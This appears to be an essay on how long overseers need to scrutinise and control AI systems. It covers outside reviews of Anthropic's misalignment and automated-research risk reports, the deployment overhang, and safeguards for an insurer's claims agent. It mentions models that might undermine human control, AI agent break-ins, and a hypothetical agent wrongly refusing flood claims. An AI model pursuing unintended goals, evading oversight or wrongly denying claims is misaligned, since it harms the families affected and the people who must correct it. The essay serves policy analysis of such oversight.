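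METR's reviews of Anthropic show how long careful outside scrutiny can take, and what it can establish. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the company's claim that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. A misaligned model pursues goals its developers didn't intend. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was true, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

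Safety that rests on models' limited capability lasts only until the models improve, even if nobody removes a check or ignores a warning. The review was fairly light and relied on Anthropic's own internal report, so a deeper one might have been more or less reassuring. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication, though it made no redactions.

METR had much more access for its next review, published on 5 November. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that automates research. Anthropic had published its own assessment in August, so outsiders had some information by then, but they had to wait until 113 days after 15 July to learn that independent experts thought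 the models might already have crossed the threshold.

Other overseers can't easily check METR's judgment. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. That is a reasonable commercial concern, but a regulator that wanted to act on the findings might have to gather the evidence again, which would add months to its decision.

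Overseers also don't know how much time they have. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no settled way to measure whether increasingly powerful AI might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead. A regulator that thinks T could be from six to 24 months should prepare to act within six months.

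The European Union's AI Act also covers organisations that use AI, including insurers. Its list of high-risk uses includes pricing and risk assessment for life and health insurance, but not the settlement of household claims. As adopted in 2024, the Act was due to apply most of its duties for high-risk uses from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these duties to as late as 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards that firms would need were not ready. The extra 16 months would matter little to an insurer that takes 24 months to authorise an agent released in January 2026, because the agent would start work in January 2028, a month after the duties applied. If the insurer took 12 months, the agent would work for 11 months before the duties applied.

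### Whether delay stores up a sudden release

When the adoption lag shrinks, AI agents' influence grows faster than their capability for a time, so a long delay could end in a sudden increase in influence. This can happen when models improve but firms don't give them more authority, which widens the deployment overhang, the gap between what models can do and what firms let them do. Pressure from a rival or an emergency may then lead firms to close that gap all at once.

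Suppose the insurer's agent wrongly refuses 2% of flood claims, and nobody knows. If the insurer lets it decide 100 flood claims a month and takes three months to notice the fault, six families will be wrongly refused. If the insurer instead keeps the agent idle for two years, it will learn nothing about the fault in that time. When it then switches the agent on for the 40,000 claims that follow a storm, the agent could wrongly refuse 800 families in the first week.

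Vaintrob describes a similar danger for governments. A government that has adopted little AI might rush to install advanced systems after a crisis or a change of priorities. Vaintrob suggests preparing teams of AI experts who could help in an emergency. A reader who commented on *The AI Adoption Gap* doubted that this would save much time, because the government would still have to approve the new system at several levels, procure it and train its staff.

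That is a good reason to expect crises to speed up adoption less than people fear, but some obstacles are easier to remove than others. A minister can waive an approval in an afternoon, and an insurer's chief executive can suspend a security review just as quickly, but training 500 people takes much longer. In a rush, an organisation may therefore lose its checks before its staff understand the agent, which is the worst combination for oversight.

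Competition may have a similar effect on AI companies. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a complaint by the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin about the third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling increasingly dangerous models. Calvin says the new version abandoned commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally if the company could not provide enough assurance about the risks. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility and listed safety decisions that had cost the company money, such as delaying its Mythos model.

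Companies sometimes slow down despite competition. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some training to improve safety after the incidents of 2026. But these slowdowns were voluntary, and either company could choose differently when a rival gets ahead.

Ordinary firms show little sign of suddenly catching up after a delay. American firms have adopted AI at a nearly constant logistic rate for three years, even though the models improved enormously. Some delays are hard to shorten, since cleaning 20 years of claim files takes months even in an emergency. The risk of a sudden jump is greater where someone can remove the delay by changing a setting, as Anthropic did when it made auto mode the default, or where a firm has already connected its agent to live systems and only needs to raise a limit.

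### Deliberate safeguards and accidental friction

A government that wants more time could leave organisational friction alone and hope it lasts. This costs little and needs no legislation, but it targets delay poorly, because the length of a review may depend more on how busy the lawyers are than on what the agent could do.

Suppose the insurer's lawyers take eight months to review any agent. An agent that drafts letters and one that refuses injury claims would wait a total of 16 months. A deliberate policy might let the letter-writing agent start after two weeks, but require the other to spend a year making recommendations that handlers check. The two waits would then total about twelve and a half months, and the insurer would spend most of that time testing the agent that could do more harm.

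Safeguards can also reduce the time overseers need, which friction inside firms cannot do. European data protection law generally gives organisations 72 hours after learning of a personal data breach to report it to the regulator. If a similar rule had covered break-ins by AI agents, OpenAI would have had to tell Services Australia by 15 August at the latest, 26 days sooner than it did. The agency would still have learned of the breach up to 57 days after it happened, because a reporting deadline doesn't make a company look for incidents. A rule requiring companies to search their agents' records every week would address the larger part of the delay.

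Much stronger measures can require drastic enforcement. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that enforcing the rules against the spread of nuclear weapons has taken an international agency, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Those rules were somewhat enforceable because nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. AI misuse has no bottleneck quite like it. Payment limits and incident reports are ordinary regulation and need nothing so drastic, but they do nothing about a criminal who runs an agent at home. An insurer needs its own defences against him, such as software updates it can install within a day.

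The best argument for keeping accidental friction is that safeguards take time to build. Australia's government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027, at least six months after the Medicare breach. If insurers abolished their slow legal reviews tomorrow, they would speed up immediately, but their regulator would still need its 12 months. A government could avoid this gap by first requiring insurers to record their agents' decisions and to show that they can switch the agents off and still settle claims, and only then encouraging them to shorten their reviews.

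A regulator could also test how long overseers need. It could have an insurer plant a harmless fault in a test version of its agent, tell only a few people, and time how long everyone else takes to notice the fault, agree on a response and stop the agent. If those steps took five months in an exercise, the regulator could hardly count on completing them in three months during a flood.
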